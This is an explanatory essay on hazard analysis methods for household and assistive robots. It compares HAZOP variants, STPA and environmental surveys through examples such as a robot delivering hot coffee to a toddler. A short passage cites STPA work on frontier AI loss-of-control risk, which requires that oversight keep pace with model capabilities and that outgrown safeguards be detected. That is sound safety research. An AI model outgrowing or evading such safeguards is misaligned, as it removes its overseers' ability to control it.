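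The PHRIENDS analyst interpreted 42 per cent of the message deviations and the SAPHARI analyst only 4 per cent, although both were studying mobile robots with arms in factories. Differences between the robots may explain some of the gap, but with only one analyst per robot, their effect can't be separated from the analyst's. Guiochet accepts that analysts read the guide words differently, but thinks this matters little as long as the study finds every hazard, whichever guide word led to it. The SAPHARI study did end with the longest list of hazards.

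For MIRAS, he could also compare the results with a preliminary hazard analysis, an early workshop in which a safety analyst and robotics experts listed hazards without going through diagrams. The workshop recorded six of the 16 hazards: a fall caused by the robot, a fall from its seat, loss of balance without a fall, a collision with the patient, trapped clothing or body parts, and fatigue. HAZOP-UML covered all six and added ten, including a late alarm after a fall, a collision with someone other than the patient, and a robot that keeps moving after it should have switched to safe mode.

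One of the ten hazards, a robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency, came up only once, in the use case analysis. Guiochet attributes much of the improvement to the project having modelled every scenario of use. Analysing the state machine revealed no hazards beyond those found with the other diagrams, but it produced further recommendations.

The comparison is encouraging, but it covers only one robot and has no independent list of that robot's hazards, so it can't show how many hazards both methods missed. Expert teams can miss important hazards. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a fertilizer plant where an experienced HAZOP team generated 436 actions but overlooked a contributor to a later fire. Leveson developed a competing method, so she has an interest in how HAZOP compares.

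Guiochet acknowledges that the method has limits. The results of any HAZOP become questionable when the boundary of the study is too broad or poorly defined, or when there are too many or too few guide words. His diagrams leave out the surroundings, so a scenario looks the same in a bright room and a dark one, even though a patient who can't see the handles may well fall. The method covers only hazards that arise from the robot's tasks, so engineers have to address hazards such as electrocution by other means. Writing the final list of hazards also takes expertise. For example, his team listed falls caused by the robot separately from other falls because the remedies differ.

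The labor HAZOP requires would not by itself rule it out for household robots. The MIRAS analyst covered 11 use cases in less than half a month, or about one per working day. At that pace, one analyst could cover 500 household tasks in a little over two years, which a large manufacturer could easily afford. Listing the tasks and writing the conditions for each would be harder.

### A cup of coffee, delivered perfectly

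IEC's way of describing a part suits the instruction "Bring the hot coffee to my daughter" rather well. The material is coffee, the activity is carrying, the source is the kitchen and the destination is the daughter. An analyst who adds the handover as a final step could fill in a table like this:

| Element | Guide word | Deviation | Possible harm | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | More | The cup is too full | Coffee slops over someone's arm | A maximum fill level |
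| Carrying | More | The robot takes a corner too fast | It spills coffee on a passer-by | A lower speed with open cups |
| Carrying | Part of | The robot stops halfway and puts the cup on a low table | A small child pulls the cup over | A rule to use only high surfaces |
| Daughter | Other than | The robot gives the cup to a visiting four-year-old | The child burns herself | A check on who is taking the cup |
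| Handover | Before | The robot lets go before the daughter has a grip | Coffee lands in her lap | Release only after a steady pull |

These are real hazards, and a team can find them in a few minutes with the guide words. The IEC definition of harm, unlike the one in ISO 12100, also includes damage to property, so the team would record a ruined carpet too.

Now suppose the robot fills the cup to the right level, drives carefully, finds the right girl and lets go only when she has both hands around the cup. She is two years old, and a moment later she tips the coffee over herself. The harm came from carrying out the instruction exactly. The amount, route, recipient and timing were all as intended, so there is no deviation for a guide word to identify.

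Leveson makes a similar point about software in general. She argues that it contributes to accidents by doing exactly what its developers intended, in circumstances where that behaviour is unsafe. IEC tells the study leader to make sure that the design intent is correct and complete enough to begin, but places verifying that intent outside the scope of a HAZOP study. This is sensible in a chemical plant because other engineers review the design before the HAZOP team sees it, but nobody reviews a parent's request before the robot acts on it.

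A good HAZOP team can discover that an intention is bad even when a worksheet row is blank. Someone would probably ask how old the daughter is. The 2015 edition of a British best-practice guide includes a HAZOP of a written procedure, and Crawley reports that the study unexpectedly concluded that the original procedure was itself dangerous. But that team had the procedure in front of it and included people who understood the process. The manufacturer's team would not have the coffee instruction, because the parent gives it long after the team has finished its study.

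IEC's advice on timing is hard to apply to household robots for the same reason. IEC recommends carrying out a HAZOP study just before the design is frozen, when there is enough detail for the study to give meaningful answers, and reviewing the study if the design intent changes later. A household robot's mechanical design can be frozen, but its tasks change with every new request.

Guiochet's conditions suggest a better reply. An analyst could add the condition "the person receiving a hot drink is old enough to handle it" to the use case. Applying the guide word "no" would then show that a robot that never checks the condition may hand the toddler the cup. The analyst would go on to look for possible causes, such as a camera that misjudges ages, and for safeguards. But to write the condition, somebody must already have realised that hot drinks are dangerous for young children. That person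 identified the hazard, and the guide words then help to find ways the precaution might fail.

### Would "serve drinks safely" be enough?

Perhaps the fault lies in how narrowly the manufacturer stated the intention. If it had written "serve drinks safely" instead of "carry the cup to the named person", scalding a toddler would be a deviation that a HAZOP team could look for.

The literature on chemical plants offers some support. Baybutt (2014), in *Design intent for hazard and operability studies*, argues that teams working from a short checklist of process parameters probably miss scenarios and need to consider the full design intent. The consultancy Primatech makes the same point and adds that no universal standard defines what a design intent must specify. A fuller statement of purpose should therefore lead to a better study in both refineries and homes.

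Applying the guide word "no" to "serve drinks safely" gives "the robot serves a drink unsafely". The team still has to list the ways in which serving a drink can be unsafe, which is the question it started with. "More" and "reverse" don't help either. An engineer can tell when a flow rate is too high because it has a range, but "safely" has no range until someone defines one.

Suppose the team does state an intention, that the robot may give a scalding drink only to a person who is old enough, awake, sitting upright and not holding a baby. The team can then apply the six guide words to each condition. Applying "late" to "awake" leads it to consider an elderly man who was awake when the robot set out but has dozed off by the time it reaches him. Applying "part of" to the rule about babies might reveal a check that looks for a baby in the recipient's arms but not in a sling on her chest. This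 is useful, and may be all the method needs for a robot that only serves drinks. A manufacturer could spend a few months adding conditions through workshops with parents and burns specialists, and end up with a respectable analysis.

None of those conditions helps when the next instruction is "dry my socks on the heater" or "give the dog what's left of dinner". Each family of tasks needs its own conditions, written by someone who knows how that kind of task can hurt people or animals. The manufacturer could cover them all with one broad intention, such as "do what the user asks without hurting anyone". Every accident would then count as a deviation, but the team would have no elements to examine and no ranges to compare them with. A more general intention covers more instructions but gives the team less to examine. The MIRAS analysis was productive because the walking aid had 11 use cases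 and the doctors had helped to check what belonged in them.

### Deviations from what the user expects

A variant of HAZOP replaces the designer's intention with the user's expectation. Menon, Rainer and colleagues developed it to find ethical hazards, such as a loss of privacy or dignity, in assistive robots for people who are old, frail or ill. Often only the user can tell whether a robot's behaviour is intrusive, so deviation from the designer's specification would be a poor measure of intrusiveness.

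Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024), in *EHAZOP*, tried out an "ethical HAZOP" on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. They imagined that Ari would remind the user to take medication, offer a video call when the user seemed lonely, and suggest stretching exercises after a long time without movement. Participants combined one of seven guide words with one of these functions to form a question, such as what would happen if Ari offered video calls more often than the user expected.

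The answers to that question were quite subtle. Users might lose the habit of arranging calls themselves, or come to prefer the robot's company to that of other people. They might also start to doubt their own feelings because the robot keeps acting as if they were lonely when they are not, a hazard the group called "erosion of confidence". The workshop produced 21 entries, two of which do not appear in BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots. The participants were the five researchers who wrote the paper, so their favourable verdict on the method is weak evidence, as they acknowledge.

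*X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up article, places EHAZOP in a family of techniques and reports workshops with other participants. In one, thirteen pupils aged 13 to 17 at a girls' school considered the same three functions on Pepper, a smaller robot. They noticed sooner than five university researchers had that the robot's prompts might clash with cultures that value silence and stillness. Across both workshops, Menon and colleagues count three hazards missing from the British guide. These are erosion of confidence; "cultural flattening", in which the robot's prompts lead users away from their own customs; and "lack of associative control", in which users come to see company as a cure for feeling bad.

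Of the pupils who answered the question, 75 per cent thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the method. The sample was small, there was no comparison workshop, and the researchers claim no statistical significance. Neither group had time to go through all the guide words and functions.

The family's other technique, CHAZOP, or "creative HAZOP", is for writing descriptions of a robot that people without technical training can follow. Participants apply guide words such as "too much" and "late" to the plot, characters or setting of a text and then revise it. The researchers tested it on fiction that writers had brought to an arts centre in Belfast, and the writers found it helpful, especially for beginners. Nobody has yet written a CHAZOP description of a robot and then carried out an ethical hazard analysis from it.

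EHAZOP is useful for household robots because it can reveal harm in behaviour that matches the specification. A robot that offers a video call whenever its software detects loneliness may be working as its designer intended and still wear its owner down. But the participants could form their questions only because the organisers had given them one-sentence descriptions of three functions. The method also depends on someone having expectations that the robot could violate. In the coffee example, the robot does what the parent expects when it takes the cup to her daughter, and the two-year-old has no expectations about hot coffee that it could violate.

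## STPA: hazards as unsafe control actions

In the coffee example, a two-year-old comes to harm even though the robot works properly and does what her parent asked. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers accidents in which nothing breaks. Analysts list the commands that people and machines give, and work out when each command would be dangerous. Unlike a HAZOP team, they don't need to start with a deviation from anyone's intention.

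This should make STPA better suited to household robots. But analysts still need to know which commands a robot can give and which circumstances matter, and open instructions make both hard to list.

### Accidents in which no part fails

In the opening chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013), Leveson argues that most older techniques treat accidents as chains of failures. For example, a car's brakes fail, so the car doesn't stop in time and hits the one in front. To prevent such accidents, engineers fit more reliable brakes or put a barrier between one event and the next. She considers this approach adequate for 1960s systems, when engineers could find most design errors by testing and the remaining problems were mainly random hardware faults.

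Modern systems have too many interactions to test them all. Leveson therefore distinguishes component failure accidents from component interaction accidents, in which every part works as specified but the parts together cause harm. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer disabled the thrusters while the craft was still in the air. The software worked as designed, but the computer had wrong information about where the craft was.

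Leveson's theory of accidents, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses its commands using a process model, which is its information about the current state of the process. The process model in the spacecraft's computer was wrong about whether the craft had landed.

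Leveson claims that STPA finds every cause that older techniques find, and more. Independent trials would be better evidence. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. The pilot's report estimated that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, but one of the report's two authors also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and defects are easier to link to incidents after the incidents have happened.

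### From losses to loss scenarios

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, meaning the commands that lead to a hazard when a controller gives or withholds them in a particular context.
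4. Identify the loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe control action might happen, or why the process might not carry out a safe command properly.

In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough, such as "the robot arm is closer to a person than the minimum distance". ISO 12100 uses the word differently and treats a moving robot arm as a hazard in itself. Analysts often call the STPA kind a system-level hazard. They reverse it to get a system-level constraint, such as "the robot arm must keep the minimum distance".

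Suppose a collaborative robot, or cobot, hands an 8 kg metal part to an operator on an assembly line. The losses to prevent are injury to the operator and damage to the part. One system-level hazard is that neither the robot nor the operator has a secure hold on the part. In the control structure, the operator starts the handover with a button, the robot's controller commands the arm and gripper, and a force sensor in the wrist provides feedback. The controller's "release the part" command can be unsafe in four ways.

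| How the command is unsafe | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller doesn't release the part although the operator has a firm grip | The operator tugs at the part and stays within reach of the arm |
| Given | The controller releases the part when nobody is there to take it | The part falls |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The controller releases the part before the operator's grip is firm | The part lands on the operator's foot |
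| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The gripper stops opening halfway and a corner of the part stays caught | The arm pulls the operator's hand along as it withdraws |

Each example combines a command with a context. "Release the part" is safe once the operator has a firm grip but unsafe a second earlier, even though the command and the robot's movement are the same.

In the last step, the engineers look for causes. The controller might release the part too early because the wrist sensor is faulty. It might also do so with a working sensor if the programmer set the release threshold for dry parts and the factory has since started to oil them. The pull that used to indicate a firm grip may now come from slipping fingers. A correct command can also fail, for instance when the controller commands the gripper to stay closed but low air pressure lets the part slide out.

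Analysts rarely finish STPA in a single pass. According to the University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, they may find further hazards in the later steps and should add detail to the control structure as they go. Beginners can most easily get stuck on the fourth step, building loss scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for these scenarios, partly to help beginners and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

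### A cobot that takes components from an operator

Lesage's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* describes an analysis of an operator handing a component to a cobot for processing. The analysis links each unsafe control action to the hazard it could lead to, then looks for the action's possible causes.

For the command "grab component", the analysis includes a cobot that fails to take a component the operator is holding ready, which may stall the production line. If the cobot grabs a component while moving fast, it may come too close to the operator, and if it grabs before the operator has let go, it puts the operator in a dangerous area. Lesage also lists a cobot that lets go of a component before it is secure. He classes this as an error of duration because the cobot stops holding too soon, but an analyst could equally class it as a release command given too early. The category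 hardly matters as long as the analysis includes the case.

The possible causes of a dropped component include its weight, its shape and a slippery surface. The cobot's settings may also lack a check for a secure grip or be meant for a different type of component. Lesage treats people as controllers too. An untrained operator may not recognise the cobot's signals or know where it is safe to stand. The employer may have failed to provide training because it never noticed that a new starter needed it.

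Lesage concludes that STPA suits cobots well and that it revealed unsafe actions other than contact between robot and operator. He also reports that the method has no test for whether a list of unsafe control actions or causes is complete. Analysts who examine every combination soon have too many to review, while those who split the system into smaller parts may miss problems that arise between the parts. Lesage also found that STPA's recommendation to keep the number of hazards small led to hazards so abstract that they were hard to connect to safety constraints.

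He adds that analysts can apply STPA to a generic system, but that the causes they find will be imprecise until someone defines the process the system controls. His own control structure fits almost any cobot that receives components from an operator. An engineer would need to know what the components are to judge whether slipperiness is a real concern. Lesage and Alexander, who tested a cobot system's safety in simulation, describe the number of possible configurations as effectively infinite, so they had to choose which situations to test.

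### When a safety stop hides another fault

Some of the most useful results of STPA concern what people can tell about a machine's state. *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2021) analyses a robot with a heavy-duty arm on a wheeled base. The base has three modes. It drives by itself between tasks, stands still while an operator guides the arm by hand to pick something up, and follows the operator sideways while they drill a row of holes in a concrete structure. In the drilling mode, the operator stands between the robot and the concrete with their back to the base.

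They limited the analysis to the controller that drives and steers the base. Its process model has six context variables:

| Context variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Operator's position | Close, far |
| Operator's motion | Moving, stopped |
| Robot's motion | Motionless, in any direction, sideways only |
| Safety stop signal | On, off |
| Driving mode | As expected, not as expected |
| Position signal from GPS | Correct, incorrect |

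These values allow 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations. The published table covers four commands, each of which the controller can give or withhold, so a full check would involve 96 × 4 × 2 = 768 cases. The table has 33 rows, some of which stand for several cases. Adriaensen and colleagues say checking all the parameters for every controller would require specialised software.

One row describes a robot that is in the wrong mode and has a faulty position signal, with an operator close by. The safety stop prevents a collision but also hides both faults, because the base stands still, as it would if the operator were picking up a workpiece. The operator can't notice the faults until the stop ends and the robot moves. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest locking the arm during a safety stop so that the operator can feel the difference from picking mode, in which the arm moves freely. They also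 recommend putting any warning light at the handles, where the operator stands.

The stop works in this case, and an engineer who checked only that would have had no reason to change it. But the case study demonstrated the method on a single controller and did not compare it with other methods. Adriaensen and colleagues state that a full analysis would also have to cover the operator and the arm.

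### A workflow for mammography

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to MammoBot, a two-armed research prototype that holds patients in place during a breast X-ray. It is for patients who lack the upper-body strength to keep still in the required positions. Staff can't hold them because of the radiation.

Before looking for hazards, the team agreed on a description of the procedure. They worked with radiographers and radiologists, and met representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity. The resulting workflow has eight steps: start the system, identify the stage of the screening, determine the patient's posture, plan the arms' movement, position the patient, make small adjustments, take the X-ray and release the patient. The robot may move on from a step only when certain conditions hold. If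 the system can't identify the stage of the screening, for example, it waits for clarification.

The team first used SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for computer systems, to find technical and procedural deviations. They then used STPA to find unsafe actions by people, and listed each action under the step where it could occur. A radiographer might approve a planned movement without checking its safety margins, or trigger the X-ray before confirming that the patient is steady. A patient might move before the arms have returned to a safe resting position, or fail to say that something hurts. Errors were most concentrated in the steps for determining posture and positioning the patient.

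These results changed the design. One of the 19 original requirements was that the robot respond to the radiographer's commands in less than a second. Under the refined version, the robot must carry out a command only once the patient is ready and the posture is valid, and the time limit applies after those checks. A new requirement makes the robot wait for a settling period whenever the patient's posture changes.

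Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many hazards came from bad timing and misunderstandings rather than broken components. This fits Leveson's theory, but they limited the STPA part to human actions, so they were bound to find human errors. They tested the robot on a mannequin and a member of the research team, so they do not yet know how real patients will behave.

They also explain that they needed the workflow because the range of things people might do is finite but large, and depends heavily on the task. They therefore analysed a concrete scenario instead of human behaviour in the abstract. Each unsafe action belongs to one of the workflow's eight steps, except for seven general types of error, such as trusting the automation too much, that can occur at any step. The workflow thus set the boundary of the analysis. If a patient asked MammoBot to pass her a glass of water, the request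 would fall outside that boundary. MammoBot's designers can leave that function out, but buyers of a household robot would expect it.

### In which contexts is "hand over the cup" unsafe?

Suppose an analyst applies STPA to "Bring the hot coffee to my daughter". The loss is a burn. The system-level hazard is that hot liquid is within reach of someone who can't handle it safely. In the control structure, the parent gives the robot an instruction, the robot commands its wheels and arm, and its cameras supply feedback. One of the robot's control actions is "hand over the cup". The analyst considers who receives it and in what state:

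| Recipient | Coffee | Cup | Is handing it over unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16, awake | Scalding | Closed travel mug | No |
| Aged 16, asleep | Scalding | Open | Yes |
| Aged 2, awake | Scalding | Open | Yes |
| Aged 2, awake | Lukewarm | Open | Not because of burns |

A search for failures would miss the accident in the third row because nothing has broken. The analyst finds it by asking when a normal command would be dangerous. The analyst also has to consider what happens if the robot withholds the command. If the robot refuses to hand the cup to a toddler but waits beside her holding it within her reach, she is still in danger.

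Loss scenarios also explain why the robot might hand the toddler the cup. Its camera may misjudge her age, or its process model may have no entry for age. Or the parent may assume that the robot will notice that the child is too young, while the robot's software treats the parent's instruction as proof that the cup is suitable, so neither checks. The manufacturer could fix this by having the robot confirm with the parent before it gives hot liquid to a child.

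The analysis depends on which columns the analyst includes in the table. The first row, with a sixteen-year-old and a closed mug, appears safe, but it would be unsafe if the coffee contained hazelnut milk and the girl had a severe nut allergy. If the analyst left out a column for allergies, there is no blank cell to show the omission, so the table still looks complete.

Adriaensen and colleagues could take several of their variables from the machine's design, since its controller already received a stop signal, a position signal and a mode setting. An analyst has to learn about nut allergies from medicine and ordinary experience of looking after people, not from a robot's wiring diagram. Which knowledge is relevant depends on the task. The analyst needs to consider heat and perhaps allergies when the robot makes coffee, and suffocation when it is told to "put the baby's blanket in the cot".

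In *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World*, Benali and Caleb-Solly (2024) consider an assistive robot that is sent to fetch medicine, finds several boxes where it expected one, and asks the person for help. They used STPA to look for errors the user might make, and say that analysts have to customise and complete the method for each task. This is manageable for one medicine handover, but the maker of a household robot would have to do it for tasks that its customers have not yet thought of.

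The number of cases is a smaller obstacle. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At the same ratios, 500 household tasks with ten control actions each would produce 20,000 unsafe control actions and 80,000 loss scenarios. A large manufacturer might manage that many with software, and the same paper proposes using language models for the repetitive parts. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that language models were effective at working through a checklist of ways a control action could go wrong. Both approaches still need someone to supply the control actions first.

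Listing only the robot's basic commands keeps the list of control actions short, but it moves all the variety of household tasks into the list of contexts. Whatever the owner asks for, the robot can only drive, turn, raise its arm, and open or close its gripper. The manufacturer knows all these commands and can examine each one, but whether a command is safe depends on the context. Opening the gripper is safe if the robot is holding a sock over a laundry basket, and unsafe if it is holding a pan of hot oil above a dog. To distinguish the two cases, the analyst has to add variables for what the gripper holds, what is underneath and who is nearby.

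### Working at a higher level of abstraction

Perhaps the analyst should stop trying to list individual tasks. STPA doesn't require a fixed level of detail, and Mylius argues that it can cover anything from a programming error to an organisation's conflicting priorities. He applies it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems around them. These models are more like a household robot than a mammography machine is, because users can ask them for almost anything.

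*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which also applies STPA to frontier AI, includes general constraints that mention no task and apply whatever the user types. One requires that safeguards and oversight always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the AI model in use. Another requires the system to detect when the model has outgrown its safeguards, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

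A robot manufacturer could likewise start from the system-level hazard "a person receives an object that harms them" and derive the constraint "do not hand over harmful objects". That constraint covers the coffee and the nut allergy without mentioning either, and it would also cover a request that nobody has made yet.

Analysis at this level helps the manufacturer decide who is responsible for judging whether an object is suitable, so that the parent and the robot don't each leave it to the other. The manufacturer can also require the robot to announce what it is about to hand over and to whom, and to respond to a stop command from anyone in the room. If the robot can't tell whether the handover is safe, it can be required to put the object down out of reach and ask for help. None of this requires a list of tasks, and skipping the analysis would be a mistake.

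But whether an object is harmful depends on the person and the place. A kitchen knife is useful to a cook but dangerous to a toddler. A glass of water can choke someone who has trouble swallowing after a stroke, and a pillow is dangerous in a newborn's cot. To obey the constraint, the robot has to work out what the object could do to this person in this place.

In an STPA table, the constraint produces a single context variable, "harmful", with the values yes and no. The unsafe control action is handing over an object when the value is yes. In the loss scenario, the process model has the value no when the correct value is yes. Every row is correct, and the analyst can call the table complete, but it doesn't identify any of the ways an object can hurt someone. The robot has to work those out each time it fills in the value.

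Applying the constraint on frontier AI also requires someone to measure what a model can do and judge which safeguards are sufficient. A company can give that work to specialists and delay a release until they finish. A robot holding a cup has only a few seconds to decide what to do, usually with nobody there to check its answer.

The analyst can make the constraint more concrete by dividing "harmful" into categories such as too hot, too sharp, poisonous or small enough to choke on. A robot can measure some of these properties without understanding the task. For example, it could refuse to hand over anything above a fixed temperature. But a limit that is safe for toddlers would prevent it from handing the sixteen-year-old a hot coffee, and if the manufacturer allows exceptions for older people, the robot must again judge who is in front of it. The categories would also miss the pillow, which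 fits none of them.

The verb "hand" is also too narrow. Suppose the owner says "put the chair by the window", and the robot places it under an open window in a toddler's bedroom. The robot hasn't handed anyone a harmful object, but the child can now climb onto the sill. The manufacturer could widen the constraint to "do not create dangerous situations". That covers the chair, but the robot then has to recognise every dangerous situation that furniture could create.

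Lesage's experience with the generic cobot suggests that careful wording alone would not solve this problem. He had to refine his abstract hazards before he could relate them to safety constraints, and refining them depended on knowing the process. In a factory, an engineer can supply that detail before the cobot starts work. If the process is whatever the owner asks for next, the robot's software has to refine the hazards. Obi and colleagues accept this, and give a language model the instruction, a profile of the person, and descriptions of the scene and the robot's capabilities so that it can propose hazards before the robot acts. A manufacturer can use STPA to examine how such software might fail, for instance if the profile is out of date, but can't use it to list in advance the hazards the software will have to recognise.

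## Open environments: encounters outside the robot's task

A robot that only serves drinks has a fixed task, so its surroundings are the only unknown. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes how engineers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory analysed such a robot in 2011. The robot existed only on paper. The team was helping to draft ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, and wanted to find more hazards for its list. They planned to use an existing method but ended up proposing a new one.

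### A robot waiter with lidded cups

The team first broke the robot's job into tasks and subtasks. The robot waits until a customer calls it, takes an order, fetches the drink from the bar, delivers it, and asks whether everything is satisfactory. Other tasks cover cases where a drink has run out or a customer has left.

The team also wrote down its design assumptions, which include the following:

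- Drinks come in stiff polystyrene cups with lids and no handles, or in plastic bottles.
- The robot handles every drink in the same way, whether it is hot, cold or delicate.
- A bartender prepares the drinks and puts them in places the robot already knows.
- The floor is flat and has no stairs.
- The bar has its own drainage, or staff promptly clean up spills there.

These assumptions kept the analysis manageable but left little reason to consider scalds. The team imagined the robot working in a restaurant, a bar, a laboratory lounge, at a conference and at home. The assumptions suit homes less well, because few homes have a bar with a drain or use cups with lids.

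The team held six sessions between April and June 2011, using SHARD, the variant of HAZOP that the MammoBot team later used. Researchers at the University of York developed it after surveying how computers and software fail. Its guide words treat each function as a service that can go wrong in six ways. For the task "pick up the drink", they might suggest these faults:

| Guide word | Meaning | Possible fault |
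|---|---|---|
| Omission | The service is missing when it should happen | The gripper doesn't close |
| Commission | The service happens when it shouldn't | The arm picks up a cup nobody ordered |
| Early | The service happens too soon | The gripper closes before it reaches the cup |
| Late | The service happens too late | The gripper closes after the arm starts to lift |
| Coarse | A value is impossible | The software puts the cup nine metres above the bar |
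| Subtle | A value is possible but wrong | The software puts the cup two centimetres too far left |

The team's own entries for this task were sensible. If the arm doesn't move, the customer gets no drink but nobody is hurt. If the grip is too weak, the cup may slip out later and spill on the café floor, so the team suggested a separate pressure sensor. If the robot fails to open its storage compartment, the arm may smash into the door and leave sharp pieces on the floor. The work was slow, and the team applied the guide words to only part of the task model.

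### The child in the robot's path

As the sessions went on, the team talked less about which part of the robot had failed and more about where the robot was and what was near it. If a motor fault makes the robot cross the room too fast, it might only knock over a chair, but it could also hit a child, which may cause a serious injury and require the designers to add a safeguard. The team couldn't judge the severity of the fault without knowing what the robot would hit, and the guide words didn't help them find out.

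Dogramadzi and colleagues (2014) applied the guide words to the robot's internal design. This exposed many internal faults, but the only outside things it identified were those already in the task model, such as customers and tables. Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, list other things a café might contain, such as holes in the floor, children who aren't there to order drinks, pets, and guide dogs. Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that guide words can look so complete that a manufacturer wrongly believes its hazard assessment is complete.

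This is the team's account of its own discussions, not a measured comparison, but the team found the same omission in published analyses of other robots, including early results for the MIRAS walking aid and a study of a therapeutic robot for disabled children. Guiochet's later list for MIRAS included a collision with someone other than the patient, so analysts who start from tasks can still think of bystanders, though no guide word prompts them to. Dogramadzi and colleagues suggest that developers had felt little need to survey real homes because they tested personal robots in mock homes cleared of most hazards.

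Others have since given similar advice. According to the University of York's *1.1 Identifying hazards*, studying the technology and its primary task gives quite a different picture from studying the wider context. In *Introduction of Mobile Safety and Risk Assessment*, Bollinger (2023) told an industry conference that assessments of mobile robots need to go beyond the usual pairs of tasks and hazards. The table for the palletising cell consisted of such pairs.

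### Mission and non-mission interactions

The Bristol team concluded that it had analysed only the robot waiter's mission interactions, the encounters its task requires, such as handing over a cup. It had left out non-mission interactions, which are encounters with things that aren't part of the task, such as stopping for a guide dog. Each of these may be rare, but designers can reasonably foresee many of them. The robot also has to stay in working order between jobs, for example by returning to its standby position without falling over a doorstep. The team came to believe that behaviour outside the assigned task could make up most of what the robot must be able to do.

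Designers of industrial machines avoid most of this work. Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that they either prepare the environment so that non-mission interactions can't happen, or keep a person nearby to prevent or handle them. The fence around the palletising cell is an example of the first approach, because it keeps out children and dogs. The team calls such machines automatic, meaning that they do their tasks without human help but their designers have made no provision for anything else. Driverless railways are another example.

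The team defines an autonomous system as one that works without supervision in a place that nobody has prepared for it. Examples include a robot waiter in a café and a rover on another planet. The more interactions outside its mission a machine has to handle alone, the more autonomous it is. By this measure, a simple robot vacuum cleaner that copes with cables and a cat is more autonomous than a sophisticated welding robot behind a fence.

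A family can take a few precautions like those in a factory, such as fitting a stair gate, shutting the dog in another room or watching the robot while it works. But many owners will want the robot to work while they are out or asleep, and toys can be back on the floor minutes after someone clears them away. The robot therefore has to handle many of these encounters itself, and Dogramadzi and colleagues expect the extra analysis and design to make it more expensive to develop than a supervised machine.

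### A survey of the surroundings

The team's new method, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), starts with the robot's surroundings. Analysts list the things the robot might meet, whether or not its task involves them, and work out how each encounter could go wrong. They then analyse the robot's internal faults in the usual way.

A list of named objects would never end, so ESHA's guide words are broad categories. Here they are with examples from a study of a care home:

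| Category | Guide words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, other features | A staircase, polished tiles, a full-height mirror, humidity |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Points, lines, surfaces, volumes | A noisy washing machine, a trailing cable, spilt marbles, a bookcase |
| Agents, which move with a purpose | Automatic machines, autonomous systems, animals, humans | A cleaning robot, a cat, a child who plays with the robot |

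The team sorted obstacles by shape, based on how they appear to a robot's sensors. A washing machine counts as a point because the robot may detect it as a source of noise. Volumes have three further guide words, for things that are fixed in place, things that can be pushed aside, and things that move without a purpose, such as a rolling ball.

The team argues that everything is either part of the background or an object, and that every object resembles a point, a line, a surface or a volume. Environmental features don't divide so neatly, so that category includes "other features". Analysts still have to supply the examples. The guide word "surfaces" may remind someone of spilt water, but marbles won't be on the list unless someone thinks of them.

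For each item, the analysts describe the normal interaction, the ways it could fail, the consequences and possible safety measures. In one trial, they considered cases where the robot interacts not at all, too little or too much. For a rescue robot in a burning building, this could mean not detecting the fire, not going close enough, or driving into the flames.

### A guide robot at the top of the stairs

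The care home examples come from a master's student's 2012 study of a robot that guides elderly people. A resident tells the robot where they want to go, then walks beside it with one hand resting on top. The robot uses touch sensors under the hand to detect whether the resident is keeping up.

The student's worksheet for the staircase contains the following:

1. **Feature:** a staircase.
2. **Normal interaction:** the robot has wheels and can't climb stairs, so it treats them as a wall.
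3. **Failure:** the robot doesn't notice the stairs and tries to keep going.
4. **Consequences:** the robot falls downstairs, damages itself or the building, and may hit the user. A wheel that keeps spinning could burn someone.
5. **Inherent safety measures:** safer wheel materials, a robot taller than a stair, a care home without stairs, a baby gate, soft covers on the stair edges, and a warning sign.
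6. **Safeguards:** a protective stop, a bumper underneath, sensors that scan the floor, and a compass sensor to detect a fall.
7. **Instructions:** train users to remember that the robot can't climb stairs.

An analyst who started from the task "move to the destination" might have considered a wrong turn or a late stop without thinking of a staircase. The staircase comes up directly in the survey, and the student listed it twice, as an area and as an edge. Such duplicates waste a little time but do no harm.

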